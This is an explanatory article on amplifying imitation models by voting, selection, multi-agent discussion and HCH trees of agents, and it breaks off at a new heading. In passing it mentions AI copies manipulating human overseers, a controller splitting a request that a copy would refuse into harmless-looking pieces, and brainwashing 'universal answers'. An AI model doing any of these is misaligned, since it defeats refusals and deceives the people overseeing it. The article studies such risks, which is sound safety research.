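# Amplifying imitation models: debate, trees of agents, and iterated distillation and amplification

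## What an imitation model is, and what it means to amplify one

An imitation model is a machine-learning model trained to do or say what a demonstrator would. The demonstrator is usually a person or a large population of people. For example, a chess program can learn from records of human games, and a language model from human writing. Such a model is usually about as capable as whoever it copied. Amplification means combining several copies of the model, sometimes with a person directing them, into a system that answers better than one copy does. Much of the theory comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm. Researchers there reasoned that a machine confined to human behaviour would be comparatively safe but not very powerful, so they looked for ways to make it more powerful afterwards.

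### Imitation and reinforcement learning

The usual contrast is with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted to increase that reward. Training a chess model to imitate an archive of middling players' games in effect rewards it for predicting their blunders as well as their good moves. A reinforcement learner is rewarded for winning, so nothing in its training favours blunders, and it can find moves that no player in the archive ever made.

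*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of a scheme by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, arranges training methods along a spectrum. Broad reinforcement learning is at one end, and rewards a system according to how satisfied people are with the eventual consequences of its actions. The reward is hard to specify, and maximising one that is almost right can still be disastrous. Imitation is at the other end. Cotra rates it as generally the narrowest and least risky method, a claim that others contest, and says that it brings "severe limitations on capability". Between the two, a person can reward each action for looking reasonable, without waiting to see its consequences, so the difference between an imitator and a score-maximiser is one of degree.

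### Why the copy stays close to the original

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of the limit. Suppose that *k* experts label the training data, with each input going to an expert picked at random, and write *f<sub>i</sub>*(*y*|*x*) for the probability that expert *i* gives output *y* to input *x*. A learner with unlimited data and the usual prediction loss converges on the average of the experts:

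$$\hat f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

Now let *R*(*f*) be the average reward that *f* earns on some test, for instance the share of questions it gets right. Reward is linear in the probabilities, so

$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i).$$

A model that perfectly imitates a crowd performs exactly as well as the crowd's members do on average, and never better than the best member.

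The proof assumes that all the experts answer the same mix of questions, but in practice lawyers write more about law than chemists do. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the case of two experts who answer different mixes. The model can beat both only if, averaged over the test, the expert who appears more often on a question also tends to be the one who answers it better. This is how a chatbot can be competent in both cryptography and Dostoevsky when hardly any of the people it learned from were. It can cover more fields than any one of those people, but this does not make it better than the best of them in any one field. The paper also describes another way to beat the experts, in which a model combines a fact known to one expert with a fact known to another to answer a two-step question that neither could answer alone.

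The proof also assumes that the model samples its answers in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. But a user can lower the temperature setting, which makes the model choose its most likely answer more often. Suppose a demonstrator gets a question right seven times in ten and spreads the other three over many different wrong answers. A faithful copy is also right seven times in ten, but lowering its temperature far enough makes it right every time.

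To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter chess models on games from the website Lichess, using only players rated up to a set maximum. When the maximum was 1000 or 1300, the models played at a rating of about 1500 with the temperature close to zero. When it was 1500, the model did no better than its data, which the researchers connect to a lack of diversity in the games. Abreu and colleagues got a larger gain in an artificial setting, where they trained a small language model on text from 100 simulated experts. Each expert had only 20% of the facts right, but the model answered over 80% of queries correctly. However, they had drawn each expert's errors independently, and they concede that real non-experts often share misconceptions. An imitator can avoid mistakes that its demonstrators make separately, but it keeps the ones that most of them share and repeats those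 every time at low temperature.

### Three senses of "weak"

Writers on amplification often call the model that they start from "weak", and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

The word can mean *less skilled* than the person copied. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the model begins by answering at random and improves with training. In a summary of the scheme, Cotra instead assumes a first model with nearly human-level abilities, while acknowledging that this was beyond what imitation learning could achieve at the time. Some readers still objected in the comments that the assumption misrepresents the scheme.

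It can also mean *limited to short stretches of work*. The copy may be perfect, but it copies someone who works for an hour or a day and then stops. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, 2019) gives a deliberately hard case in which copies of a person who lasts one day and has never encountered calculus must together write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps no sequence of lessons could make one copy understand the theory within its day. The understanding would then have to be spread across many copies, none of which has it individually, and they would still have to produce correct sentences. Christiano says only that this "sounds like a hard problem". Better imitation would not help, since the person being copied has the same limit.

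Finally, a model can be weak because it is *inexact*. It can match its demonstrator's skill but act differently, just as two chess players with the same rating choose different moves. These differences matter more for conduct than for ability. In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, a forum post proposing to train models on the keyboard actions of households of volunteers, one participant worried that a learner might come to plan better than the people it copied, since superhuman planning is presumably simpler to describe than human planning. The post's author replied that the recorded behaviour would immediately rule out any hypothesis on which the humans were dangerously powerful planners. The participant called this a very good argument, but answered that a neural network might learn to plan in general before it learned the human limits on planning, and would be dangerous in the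 meantime. Neither of them had experimental evidence for these claims.

Dividing a long job among many copies of a model compensates for the short time each copy can work. It does little about a defect that training put into the model, because every copy has the same defect.

### Copies as a resource

Training a model is expensive, but running it again takes only more computation, and Cotra bases her argument on this. Her first model can't discover anything its human overseer couldn't, but it runs much faster than the overseer and many copies can run at once. In her example, a personal assistant has one copy schedule a client's team meetings, another handle the client's lunch order and another handle the household budget. The assistant makes the final decisions after seeing all the results.

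Copies can also work in sequence. In the simplest arrangement in *Capability amplification*, one copy reads the problem and writes a hint, and a second copy reads the problem and the hint, then answers. The pair has twice as long to think as a single copy would. The hint only has to be better than nothing to help. In a more elaborate version, a leading copy can create other copies and ask them questions. In a further version, those copies can also create copies of their own.

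A firm with the same structure would have to recruit its staff, pay them and keep them interested. Copies need no incentives in this sense, because they draw no wage and have no career, and whoever runs the group can start a thousand of them for one question and stop them a minute later. A very faithful imitation of a person might still respond to incentives as the person would. *Just Imitate Humans?* counts this as an advantage, because operators could use rewards to keep such imitations cooperative. The main drawback of copies is that they are all the same, so ten copies of someone who never learned calculus know no more calculus than one.

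### The amplification operator and distillation

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M. *Capability amplification* gives an example in which Amp(M) answers a question that M alone cannot, because the human combines facts that M can only supply separately. The human has twenty seconds to say whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. Asked directly, M answers that it does not know. The human asks how solubility is measured, and M answers that it is the amount that dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The human then asks how much of each dissolves in a litre, and M gives 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The human divides one figure by the other and replies that sugar is about six times more soluble.

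Christiano and colleagues describe the same operation as a fixed routine. H receives a question Q and proposes a subquestion Q₁, and a copy of the model returns an answer A₁. This repeats a set number of times, and then H gives a final answer A. The only standard for a good answer is in how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies, since the routine includes no outside measure. H need not be a person. Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict what H would do and use it in H's place, and Hubinger lets M itself stand in for H some of the time. In the simplest cases, H is replaced by a few lines of code that send one question to many copies and count the answers.

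Because H does part of the work, comparing Amp(M) with M can be misleading. At the start of training, when Christiano and colleagues' model answers at random, the combined system is about as good as H alone. It easily beats M, but the copies contribute nothing to its performance. A careful experiment therefore also measures how well H performs without the copies.

Amp(M) is also slow. In Christiano's example, M takes one second and Amp(M) may take a day. Distillation addresses this by training one model to reproduce the outputs of the slower or larger system, so that a single run gives roughly what the whole group would have given. Distillation is also commonly used outside this research. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, copying what a model has learned through reinforcement learning takes far less compute than the reinforcement learning did.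 However, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* notes that distillation may introduce small errors of its own.

We need to ask whether any such group is more capable than one copy and whether it is as well behaved. *Capability amplification* combines these questions, ranking one system above another if people would be at least as happy with it in any situation likely to arise in practice. They are better kept separate, because a group can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a controller might split a request that any single copy would refuse into pieces that each look harmless. If the copies answer every piece, the group is more capable than one copy but worse behaved. Cotra's summary also treats good behaviour as a separate requirement, which both amplification and distillation have to meet.

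There are four main ways to build the group or to use what it produces.

- **Sampling, voting and selection.** Many copies attempt the same question, and a rule takes the commonest answer or a checker picks out the best one. This can work only if some of the attempts are right and the rule is able to find them.
- **Trees of agents.** One copy splits a question and passes the parts to other copies, which may split them again, and the answers come back up to be combined. The idealised version, in which a person consults perfect imitations of that same person, goes by the name HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".
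- **Debate.** Two copies defend opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides who won. A copy in a tree has no stake in the final answer, whereas a debater answers each subquestion with a side to defend, and the hope is that its opponent will expose any cheating.
- **Iterated distillation and amplification.** Developers train a new model on the output of the group, build a new group from that model, and repeat. In symbols, each round sets M<sub>n+1</sub> = Distill(Amp(M<sub>n</sub>)).

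### Which present systems are imitators

A language model that has only been pretrained on human text is an imitation model in the full sense. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, describes how a model that learns to continue books, news articles and forum threads has to learn something about the people who wrote them. A prompt alone can turn such a model into a rudimentary assistant. One early method put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, and the model predicted how the text would continue.

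The leading assistants of 2025 and 2026 have had a good deal of training beyond imitation. Developers reinforce the responses they prefer and, as *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes, also apply reinforcement learning with rewards based on automatic checks, such as unit tests for code and proof checkers for mathematics. A program that passes its unit tests is rewarded whether or not a person would have written it that way. Developers use this training partly to get past the ceiling on imitation. *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) quotes the researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who say that in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge available from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit".

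The share of training this takes up is harder to determine because laboratories publish little about it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the best share of computing to spend on reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Commercial models are far larger, so these figures indicate little more than the direction of the trend. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.7, one of its 2026 models, "underwent substantial post-training". It also lists text generated by other models among the training data, so even the imitative part of the training did not copy only people.

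Marks and colleagues think an assistant of this kind still largely counts as an imitator. In their account, the later training refines one of the many characters the model learned to simulate, and the assistant's behaviour still follows from that character's traits. They are unsure how complete this account is. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the same idea, leaves open whether the later training also gives a model goals beyond producing plausible text, and raises the worry that longer and more intensive training will make future systems less like simulated people. A model distilled from one of these assistants is an odd case, since it is trained to imitate but its demonstrator is a product of reinforcement learning.

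Researchers who have copies of a current assistant vote, delegate or debate are therefore mostly testing models that are not pure imitators. This matters little for capability, because researchers can compare a group with its members however the members were trained. It matters more for behaviour, because the original case for amplification assumed members that do only what a decent person would do, and we can't assume this of a model that has also learned to maximise a score.

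## Many attempts at the same question: sampling, voting and selection

The simplest amplifier sends one question to several copies of a model and returns the answer that most of them give. Suppose the question has two possible answers, each copy is right 70% of the time, and the copies make their mistakes independently. With three copies, the majority is right when all three are right (34.3%) or exactly two are (44.1%), which comes to about 78%. For an odd number *n* of copies, each right with probability *p*, the chance that the majority is right is

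$$\sum_{i=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}.$$

Eleven copies reach about 92%, and 101 copies pass 99.9%. Voting lowers accuracy when the copies are usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, eleven voting together are right about 25% of the time.

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one does not need an outright majority. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that it only has to be the likeliest single answer. Write *K* for the number of possible answers and Δ for the gap in probability between the right answer and the commonest wrong one. Once the number of copies *N* is larger than *K*/Δ², the vote is right with probability at least

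$$1-e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\,-\,1\right)^{2}},$$

which approaches 1 as *N* grows. This is a cautious guarantee. With four options and a gap of 20 percentage points it promises nothing until there are more than 100 copies, though in practice five are often enough to help.

The standard version for language models is called self-consistency. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) describes it as having the model reason through the problem several times, with some randomness in its word choice, and selecting the most common final answer. This differs from lowering the temperature, which favours the most likely next word at each step, because the vote adds together all the lines of reasoning that reach the same answer. Counting doesn't work for essays or computer programs, because two are rarely identical. A variant called universal self-consistency instead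 has a model read all the responses and pick the one that agrees best with the rest. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), one team found that weighting votes by each copy's reported confidence did slightly better than plain counting, provided that the team first corrected the confidence figures for bias.

### Errors that the copies share

Now suppose all the copies share a misconception that leads them to the same wrong answer on 10% of questions. If each copy is still right 70% of the time overall, it must get about 78% of the other questions right. Eleven copies then reach about 88% accuracy instead of 92%, and adding more copies cannot raise accuracy above 90%.

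Copies of an imitation model are likely to share errors, because the model keeps the mistakes that most of its demonstrators made. The copies usually differ only in the random numbers used to choose words. With enough votes, the winning answer is the one the model gives most often to that question, whether or not it is right.

A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much voting will help. One model might have a 70% chance of being right on every question, and a large vote would bring it close to 100%. Another might always be right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest, and a vote among a thousand copies of it would still score 70%. Real models are somewhere in between, since some questions are harder than others. If one copy fails, the question is probably hard, so the next copy is more likely to fail too.

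### Reliability amplification

In 2016 Christiano proposed a scheme of this kind for good behaviour, which he called reliability amplification. He worried that many copies working together on one task would be more capable than a single copy but less reliable. If each of ten copies has a 1% chance of acting badly, and one bad contribution is enough to spoil the result, the task goes wrong 9.6% of the time.

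His remedy was to draw three agents, let them talk, and have each propose an action. Each agent then votes for all the proposals it approves of, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals. Two bad agents could outvote a good one, but if 1% of agents are bad, this happens only about 0.03% of the time. The difficult case is one bad agent and two good ones. The scheme helps here only if the good agents can recognise good proposals better than chance. Otherwise the group is in effect choosing at random, and its failure rate stays at about 1%.

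Engineers have long run the same calculation on three computers and taken the majority result. This works because computers that function correctly all produce the same output, but a question about what to do can have many acceptable answers. Christiano imagined agents that each choose at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the agents with good answers cannot agree on one, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%.

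In a task with several steps, each agent's first step may only make sense as part of its own plan, so choosing that step commits the group to that agent. For voting to remain a protection, the agents would have to agree on a plan that any of them could continue. They must also be about equally able, since a malicious superintelligence could probably manipulate two well-meaning humans whatever the voting rules. The group loses some capability because agents spend time criticising one another's proposals instead of working on the task.

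Christiano hoped to alternate this procedure with others that raise capability. Each agent has some chance ε of being bad. If voting cuts ε to roughly ε², and combining copies for harder work only multiplies it by a constant, then alternating the two reduces ε overall when ε is small enough. If voting only cuts ε by a constant factor, the result depends on whether that reduction is larger than the increase from combining copies. He thought success plausible but not certain.

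The calculation assumes that each agent is drawn independently and is either always good or always bad. Three copies of one trained network are not independent, because they share its defects, so voting alone protects only against occasional lapses. Some inputs might also make any copy behave badly. For example, a manipulative argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade ten. Christiano treated this as a separate problem, which he called security amplification, and hoped to solve it by having the group break each input into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

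### Coverage and selection

A vote discards a right answer that only a few of the copies find. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) therefore measure coverage and selection separately in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. Coverage is the chance that at least one attempt is correct. Selection means picking out a correct attempt without knowing the answer. Selection depends on whether the available evidence distinguishes good attempts from bad ones, which they call identifiability.

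Coverage rises quickly with more attempts, as long as each has some chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A model that solves a problem one time in five has about an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts.

More attempts do not by themselves make the right one easier to recognise. The proof uses a case much like Christiano's hundred answers. There are *M* possible answers, exactly one of which is bad, and the model chooses among them at random. For any two answers *i* and *j*, a useful selector must pick *j* over *i* more than half the time if *i* is the bad one, and *i* over *j* more than half the time if *j* is. But the attempts look the same in both cases, so a selector that uses only the attempts will behave the same way in both and can't meet both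 requirements. It needs other evidence, such as the result of running a program or the opinion of a reviewer who knows something about the task.

That evidence can be weak. In their procedure, the model makes *k* attempts and critics check each attempt *m* times, discarding any that fails a check. Comparators then judge every surviving pair *r* times, the majority settles each pair, and the attempt that wins the most pairings goes forward. If the pool contains a good attempt, the chance of ending up with a bad one is at most

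$$k^{2}\,e^{-\beta m-2r\sigma^{2}}.$$

Here β is the probability that a single check rejects a bad attempt. Given one good attempt and one bad one, the comparator picks the good one with probability at least ½ + σ, where σ is its edge over guessing. The number of comparisons *r* must be odd to avoid ties. A bad attempt survives *m* checks with probability at most *e*<sup>−β*m*</sup>, and then wins a best-of-*r* contest against a good one with probability at most *e*<sup>−2*r*σ²</sup>. The factor *k*² overestimates the number of pairs in which this could happen.

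Suppose there are eight attempts with five checks on each, β = 0.3 and σ = 0.2. Pushing the bound below 1% then takes 91 comparisons of every pair. If σ is only 0.1, it takes 365, because halving the edge roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. A weak judge can be enough in principle, but a better judge needs far fewer comparisons.

The bound also assumes that critics never reject a good attempt and that repeated judgments are independent. Sunkaraneni and colleagues relax the first assumption by adding a term *m*γ, where γ is the chance that a check rejects a good attempt. Too many checks can therefore do harm. The independence assumption is more doubtful, because a judge model asked the same question again may well make the same mistake.

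No selector can find a correct attempt in a pool that has none. On some problems the model's chance of success may be exactly zero, and Sunkaraneni and colleagues call these blind spots. If *B* is the share of such problems, coverage approaches 1 − *B* as the number of attempts grows and never exceeds it. For a task that takes up to *L* steps, their bound on the total chance of failure is

$$L\left[\,B+R_k+k^{2}e^{-\beta m-2r\sigma^{2}}\right],$$

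where *B* now refers to the worst step and *R<sub>k</sub>* is the chance that *k* attempts miss, by bad luck, something the model could have found. More attempts reduce *R<sub>k</sub>* and better judging reduces the last term, but neither affects *B*. Adding a different model can reduce it, if that model can solve problems that the original can't.

### What selection recovered in practice

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks scored by tests hidden from the model. A single attempt by GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the tasks. With eight attempts per task, at least one attempt worked on 79.0% of them. Critics and comparators, which also had no access to the hidden tests, chose a working patch on 76.4% of tasks, so selection recovered 78.3% of the possible gain over a single attempt. However, the 67.0% came from a separate run.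 The eight attempts averaged 68.4%, and selection recovered about three-quarters of the possible gain over that average.

On 89% of the tasks that the system still failed, none of the eight patches worked. Doubling the attempts to sixteen raised coverage only to 79.2%. This small gain suggests a blind spot, though sixteen attempts are too few to distinguish a problem the model never solves from one it solves very rarely. A faulty hidden test that rejected correct patches would produce the same result.

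Extra judging stopped helping early. On the same pool, comparing each pair once gave 75.5%, three times gave 76.2%, and fifteen times gave 75.9%. If the theorem's assumptions had held, the score should have kept rising towards 79.0%. Either the comparator did no better than chance on the remaining pairs or it kept repeating its errors. Both would limit repeated comparison in the same way that shared mistakes limit voting.

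Sunkaraneni and colleagues ran similar tests on other tasks. For the two mathematics sets, the simple rule in the table is a majority vote. For LiveCodeBench it is a filter using publicly available tests, and for SWE-bench it is to choose the patch most similar to the others.

| Task | Model making the attempts | One attempt | Simple rule | Judge model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, harder levels | Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% | 58.6% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
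| GSM-Plus (school mathematics) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.1% | 66.9% | 75.5% | 83.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.2% | 75.2% | 75.2% | 81.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 62.6% | 61.0% | 74.8% |

The mathematics gains are large and well above those from voting. But they don't purely show a model amplified by its own copies, because the judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was from a newer generation than the models making the attempts. Judging also used 98% of all the text processed, and some of the improvement may come from the judge working out the answers itself. On formal proofs, selection raised the score from 19.5% to 25.0%, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.064). Coverage was 32.3%.

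In other cases selection failed or wasn't needed. For Gemma's patches, the judge did worse than the similarity rule, and slightly worse than choosing the shortest patch (62.8%). On CommonGen, a task of writing text that includes required concepts, selection lowered the score from 80.5% to 73.0% because the comparators' preferences didn't match the scoring criteria. In Blocksworld, a planning puzzle, selection raised the score from 59.5% to 99.0%, but a simple program that checks plans did equally well with about a sixth of the computation.

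Critics that score attempts one at a time also approve too many of them. On GSM-Plus with eight attempts, two or more attempts tied for the top score on 93% of questions, and choosing by critics alone (62.8%) was worse than a majority vote.

The clearest evidence that information matters comes from a test that gave the comparator access to the rest of the code while keeping the pool of patches from Qwen3.6-27B fixed. The comparator's edge σ rose from 0.04 to 0.09 and the share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, while coverage stayed at 79.2%.

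### Discussion among equals

Copies can also read one another's answers and revise their own before they vote. Yilun Du and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as "multiagent debate", a name that much of the later literature uses. The method is closer to a discussion, because the copies have no sides to defend and no judge to persuade, unlike the two opponents in the adversarial debate proposed for AI safety.

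*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) compared several discussion methods with self-consistency and other alternatives, using GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions. No method did best on all seven. With its best settings, Du's method scored 64% on medical licensing questions, against 60% for self-consistency. On a smaller set of clinical questions it scored 73%, against 78% for self-consistency and 76% for a single copy. The results of discussion also depended on its settings. When the researchers chose settings on some datasets and tested them on another, most discussion methods did worse than a single copy on non-medical questions. One method included a "devil" assigned to disagree, which often argued the group out of correct answers. But by adjusting how readily the agents agreed, the researchers got a discussion method to outperform every alternative they tried.

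Choi and colleagues separated the effect of discussion from that of the vote that ends it. They ran five copies on seven benchmarks and scored a vote taken before any discussion. For Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1% and the immediate vote 76.9%. The best form of discussion reached 73.8%, and when every copy saw every other copy's answers for five rounds, the score fell to 70.5%. For Llama3.1-8B, a single copy averaged 62.0%, the vote 72.4% and the best discussion 69.9%. Discussion beat the vote on some benchmarks, including commonsense questions with Qwen (85.7% against 83.0%). With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, both scored around 94% on school mathematics.

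They explain this with a model in which each copy holds a tally for every possible answer, and gives an answer with probability proportional to its tally. After each round it adds one to the tally of an answer for each copy that gave it. This works like an urn with seven red balls and three blue ones. Draw a ball, then put it back with another of the same colour. Seven times in ten the red share rises to 8/11, and three times in ten it falls to 7/11. The average is still exactly 7/10. In the same way, if *p<sub>t</sub>* is a copy's probability of giving the right answer after round *t*, and the copies it listens to are on average as good as it is, then

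$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{t}\mid \text{the tallies after round } t-1\,]=p_{t-1}.$$

Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A discussion may lead the group to a right answer or a wrong one, but the expected accuracy of each copy doesn't change. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the five copies stayed roughly flat from round to round.

Discussion can still make the final vote less accurate. Copies that have read the same answers no longer make independent mistakes, so a vote among them corrects fewer. This can lower the group's accuracy towards that of a single copy, but it doesn't easily explain a score well below that. In arithmetic, one copy of Qwen averaged 81%, an immediate vote scored 99%, and a vote after three rounds of open discussion scored 67%, so the copies were probably giving up right answers. *iMAD* (2025) cites other studies in which discussion overturned correct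 answers, and its method starts a discussion only when it seems likely to help. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) likewise warns that copies can converge on a wrong answer under social pressure.

The urn model leaves out the reasons that real copies exchange along with their answers. If sound reasons are more persuasive than unsound ones, right answers will spread further than wrong ones and discussion will raise accuracy. This condition is the same as requiring a positive σ in selection. To measure how much it could help, Choi and colleagues used the answer key to stop any copy from changing its answer once it was right. Five rounds of discussion then reached 82.9%, well above the vote. Without the key, they had copies keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised the accuracy of two-round discussion from about 73% to 76%, still no better than voting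 at the start.

A newer comparison, *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), is more favourable to discussion. Du's kind of discussion beat single-agent baselines on most datasets, and cooperative formats consistently did better than adversarial ones. However, those baselines were one model answering directly or reasoning step by step, which is easier to beat than a vote. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had criticised the field for weak comparisons and recommended discussions among different models.

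Giving copies of one model different roles is an easier way to get variety, but the results are mixed. Choi and colleagues told copies of Qwen2.5-7B to act as a doctor, a psychologist and other professionals. On medical questions, the best discussion among them scored 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for a vote. On school mathematics, with a different set of roles, the best discussion scored 89.0%, compared with 93.7% for a vote.

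## Trees of agents: copies that delegate to copies

Copies that vote or discuss all work on the same question. A tree of agents divides a question among the copies, so the group can take on questions that are too long for any single copy. The theory of such trees starts from the ideal case, HCH.

### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano defined HCH in January 2016, in a short post that he later republished as *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). A person named Hugh has a machine that answers questions. When Hugh asks it a question Q, the machine gives exactly the answer that Hugh would give to Q if he had the same machine to consult. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on. Write H(Q, M) for Hugh's answer to Q when he can consult a machine M. HCH is then a machine for which

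$$\mathrm{HCH}(Q)=H(Q,\mathrm{HCH})\quad\text{for every question } Q.$$

Readers of the post asked where this recursion stops. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, so does each copy, and nobody answers it. The commenter Vaniver replied that Hugh can answer a question himself when he is able to, and otherwise pass on only parts of it. The tree then ends in questions small enough for one person to answer.

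If the questions do not get smaller, the equation can have many solutions, some of them strange. Another commenter, cousin_it, imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. If every copy returns it, each does what Hugh would do after reading it, so the equation holds. Christiano agreed that the definition does not pick out a single answer in such cases, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

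A limit on the number of calls guarantees that the tree ends. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by the research organisation Ought, describes a scheme in which the worker at the top has a budget of *n* calls. Each worker who asks a subquestion decides how many of her remaining calls the next worker may use. HCH is the limiting case in which *n* has no bound.

### One question, down the tree and back

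Ought's example is the question "What is 351 × 5019?" Each worker has fifteen minutes and sees only the question she receives, the subquestions she has asked and the replies to them. The work could go as follows.

| Copy | Question it receives | Replies it gets from below | Its own reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | What is 351 × 5019? | 1,505,700; 250,950; 5,019 | 1,761,669 |
| A | What is 300 × 5019? | 15,057 | 1,505,700 |
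| A1 | What is 3 × 5019? | none | 15,057 |
| B | What is 50 × 5019? | none | 250,950 |
| C | What is 1 × 5019? | none | 5,019 |

Copy A1 isn't given the original question, 351 × 5019. If it mistakenly replies 15,047, copy A appends two zeros as before, the top copy adds up the three parts correctly, and the final answer is wrong by a thousand. Neither copy A nor the top copy sees the step where A1 made the mistake.

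Vaniver described how the same process might work on a mathematical conjecture. Hugh cannot prove it, but sees that he could if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for each separately. The copy working on A may ask for three smaller lemmas. Each copy sends back a proof, a disproof or a report that it could not make progress. Copies in different branches cannot see one another's work, so they may prove the same useful lemma thousands of times. Ought suggests storing every reply and reusing it when the same question comes up again. This reduces the number of calls, but a mistake in a stored reply reaches every branch that uses it.

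Language models can already work this way. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies systems in which a model that reaches a subproblem starts a new instance of itself. The new instance has the same weights, and its context contains only the subproblem. It can solve the subproblem itself or make further calls, and only its answer goes back to the parent.

### Trees built from a real learner

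Nobody can make a perfect copy of Hugh, so Christiano also defined versions of HCH that use a learning algorithm. For a predictor P, HCH<sup>P</sup> is P's prediction of what Hugh would say after consulting HCH<sup>P</sup>. Developers could train P by giving Hugh a question and access to the current system, recording his answer, and adjusting P to predict it.

This differs from P's prediction of HCH. To predict HCH itself, P would have to guess directly what the ideal tree of perfect Hughs would conclude, and it could use everything it knows. A predictor that knew a lot of chemistry might reason that the ideal tree would eventually answer a chemistry question correctly, and so give the correct answer itself. In HCH<sup>P</sup>, P predicts a Hugh who has only the replies that P supplied. If those replies leave him confused, the accurate prediction is a confused answer. Christiano therefore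 expects HCH<sup>P</sup> to make worse predictions in general. But it is easier to implement, because developers can observe what Hugh says after he consults a real machine, whereas they have no recorded answers from HCH to train on.

The other main variant replaces the predictor with A, a reinforcement learner. Christiano defines max-HCH<sup>A</sup> as A's output when it maximises Hugh's evaluation, where Hugh consults max-HCH<sup>A</sup> before he gives that evaluation. The system proposes an answer and then helps Hugh score it. It maximises his evaluation instead of predicting his answer, so it does not imitate him, and the safety case based on copying a decent person does not apply.

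Neither variant can be more capable than the learner inside it, because P makes every prediction that HCH<sup>P</sup> outputs and A produces every output of max-HCH<sup>A</sup>. This is consistent with amplification, where Amp(M) outperforms M by running it many times, because M is a model whose training has finished. P is a learning algorithm, so it can go on to learn what a group of copies would say. HCH<sup>P</sup> is limited by what P can learn rather than by Hugh's own ability, so it can surpass him if P is good enough.

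It is less clear whether the variants would reach that limit. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCH<sup>A</sup> probably could and HCH<sup>P</sup> probably could not. He gave no argument, but his intuition fits the training rules, since A can use any method that leads to a high score, while P gets credit only for what Hugh would have said. Christiano also expected that a more guarded Hugh would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect Hugh's interests.

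### Messages and pointers

In the original definition, a copy receives a question, may ask subquestions, gives its answer and disappears. *Epistemology of HCH*, a forum post by Adam Shimi, explains that this version is now called "weak HCH" because Christiano later described a stronger one.

Every message in weak HCH has to be short enough for its reader. A tree of fifteen-minute workers could not sort a list of a million items, because the list would be too long to give to the worker at the top. Ought gets around this with pointers, short labels that stand for pieces of text as a link stands for a web page. A worker can open a pointer to read the text, or pass the pointer on unopened. A book is represented by its first few sentences and a pointer to the rest, so no worker has to handle more than a page at a time.

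In strong HCH, copies can also hold pointers to one another. A worker who creates a copy gets a pointer to it, say @1. When she sends @1 a message, she receives a reply and a second pointer, @2, to the copy as it was after the exchange. She can continue with @2, go back to @1 as if the exchange had never happened, or give either pointer to someone else. If the reply puzzles her, she can ask @2 what it meant.

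Ought points out that people do not work like this, since nobody can return an employee to an earlier state of mind. Ought instead gives the written notes to a new worker, so anything the previous worker did not write down is lost. Returning to an earlier state is easier with language models, because their operators can save everything a copy has read and written and resume from that point as often as they like.

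Christiano thought pointers mattered a lot. Cousin_it asked him for the hardest problem that a tree of ten levels could solve if each person had one day and ten questions. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion members, who together do three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it replied that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people at each level would do with their day.

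### What a tree can compute

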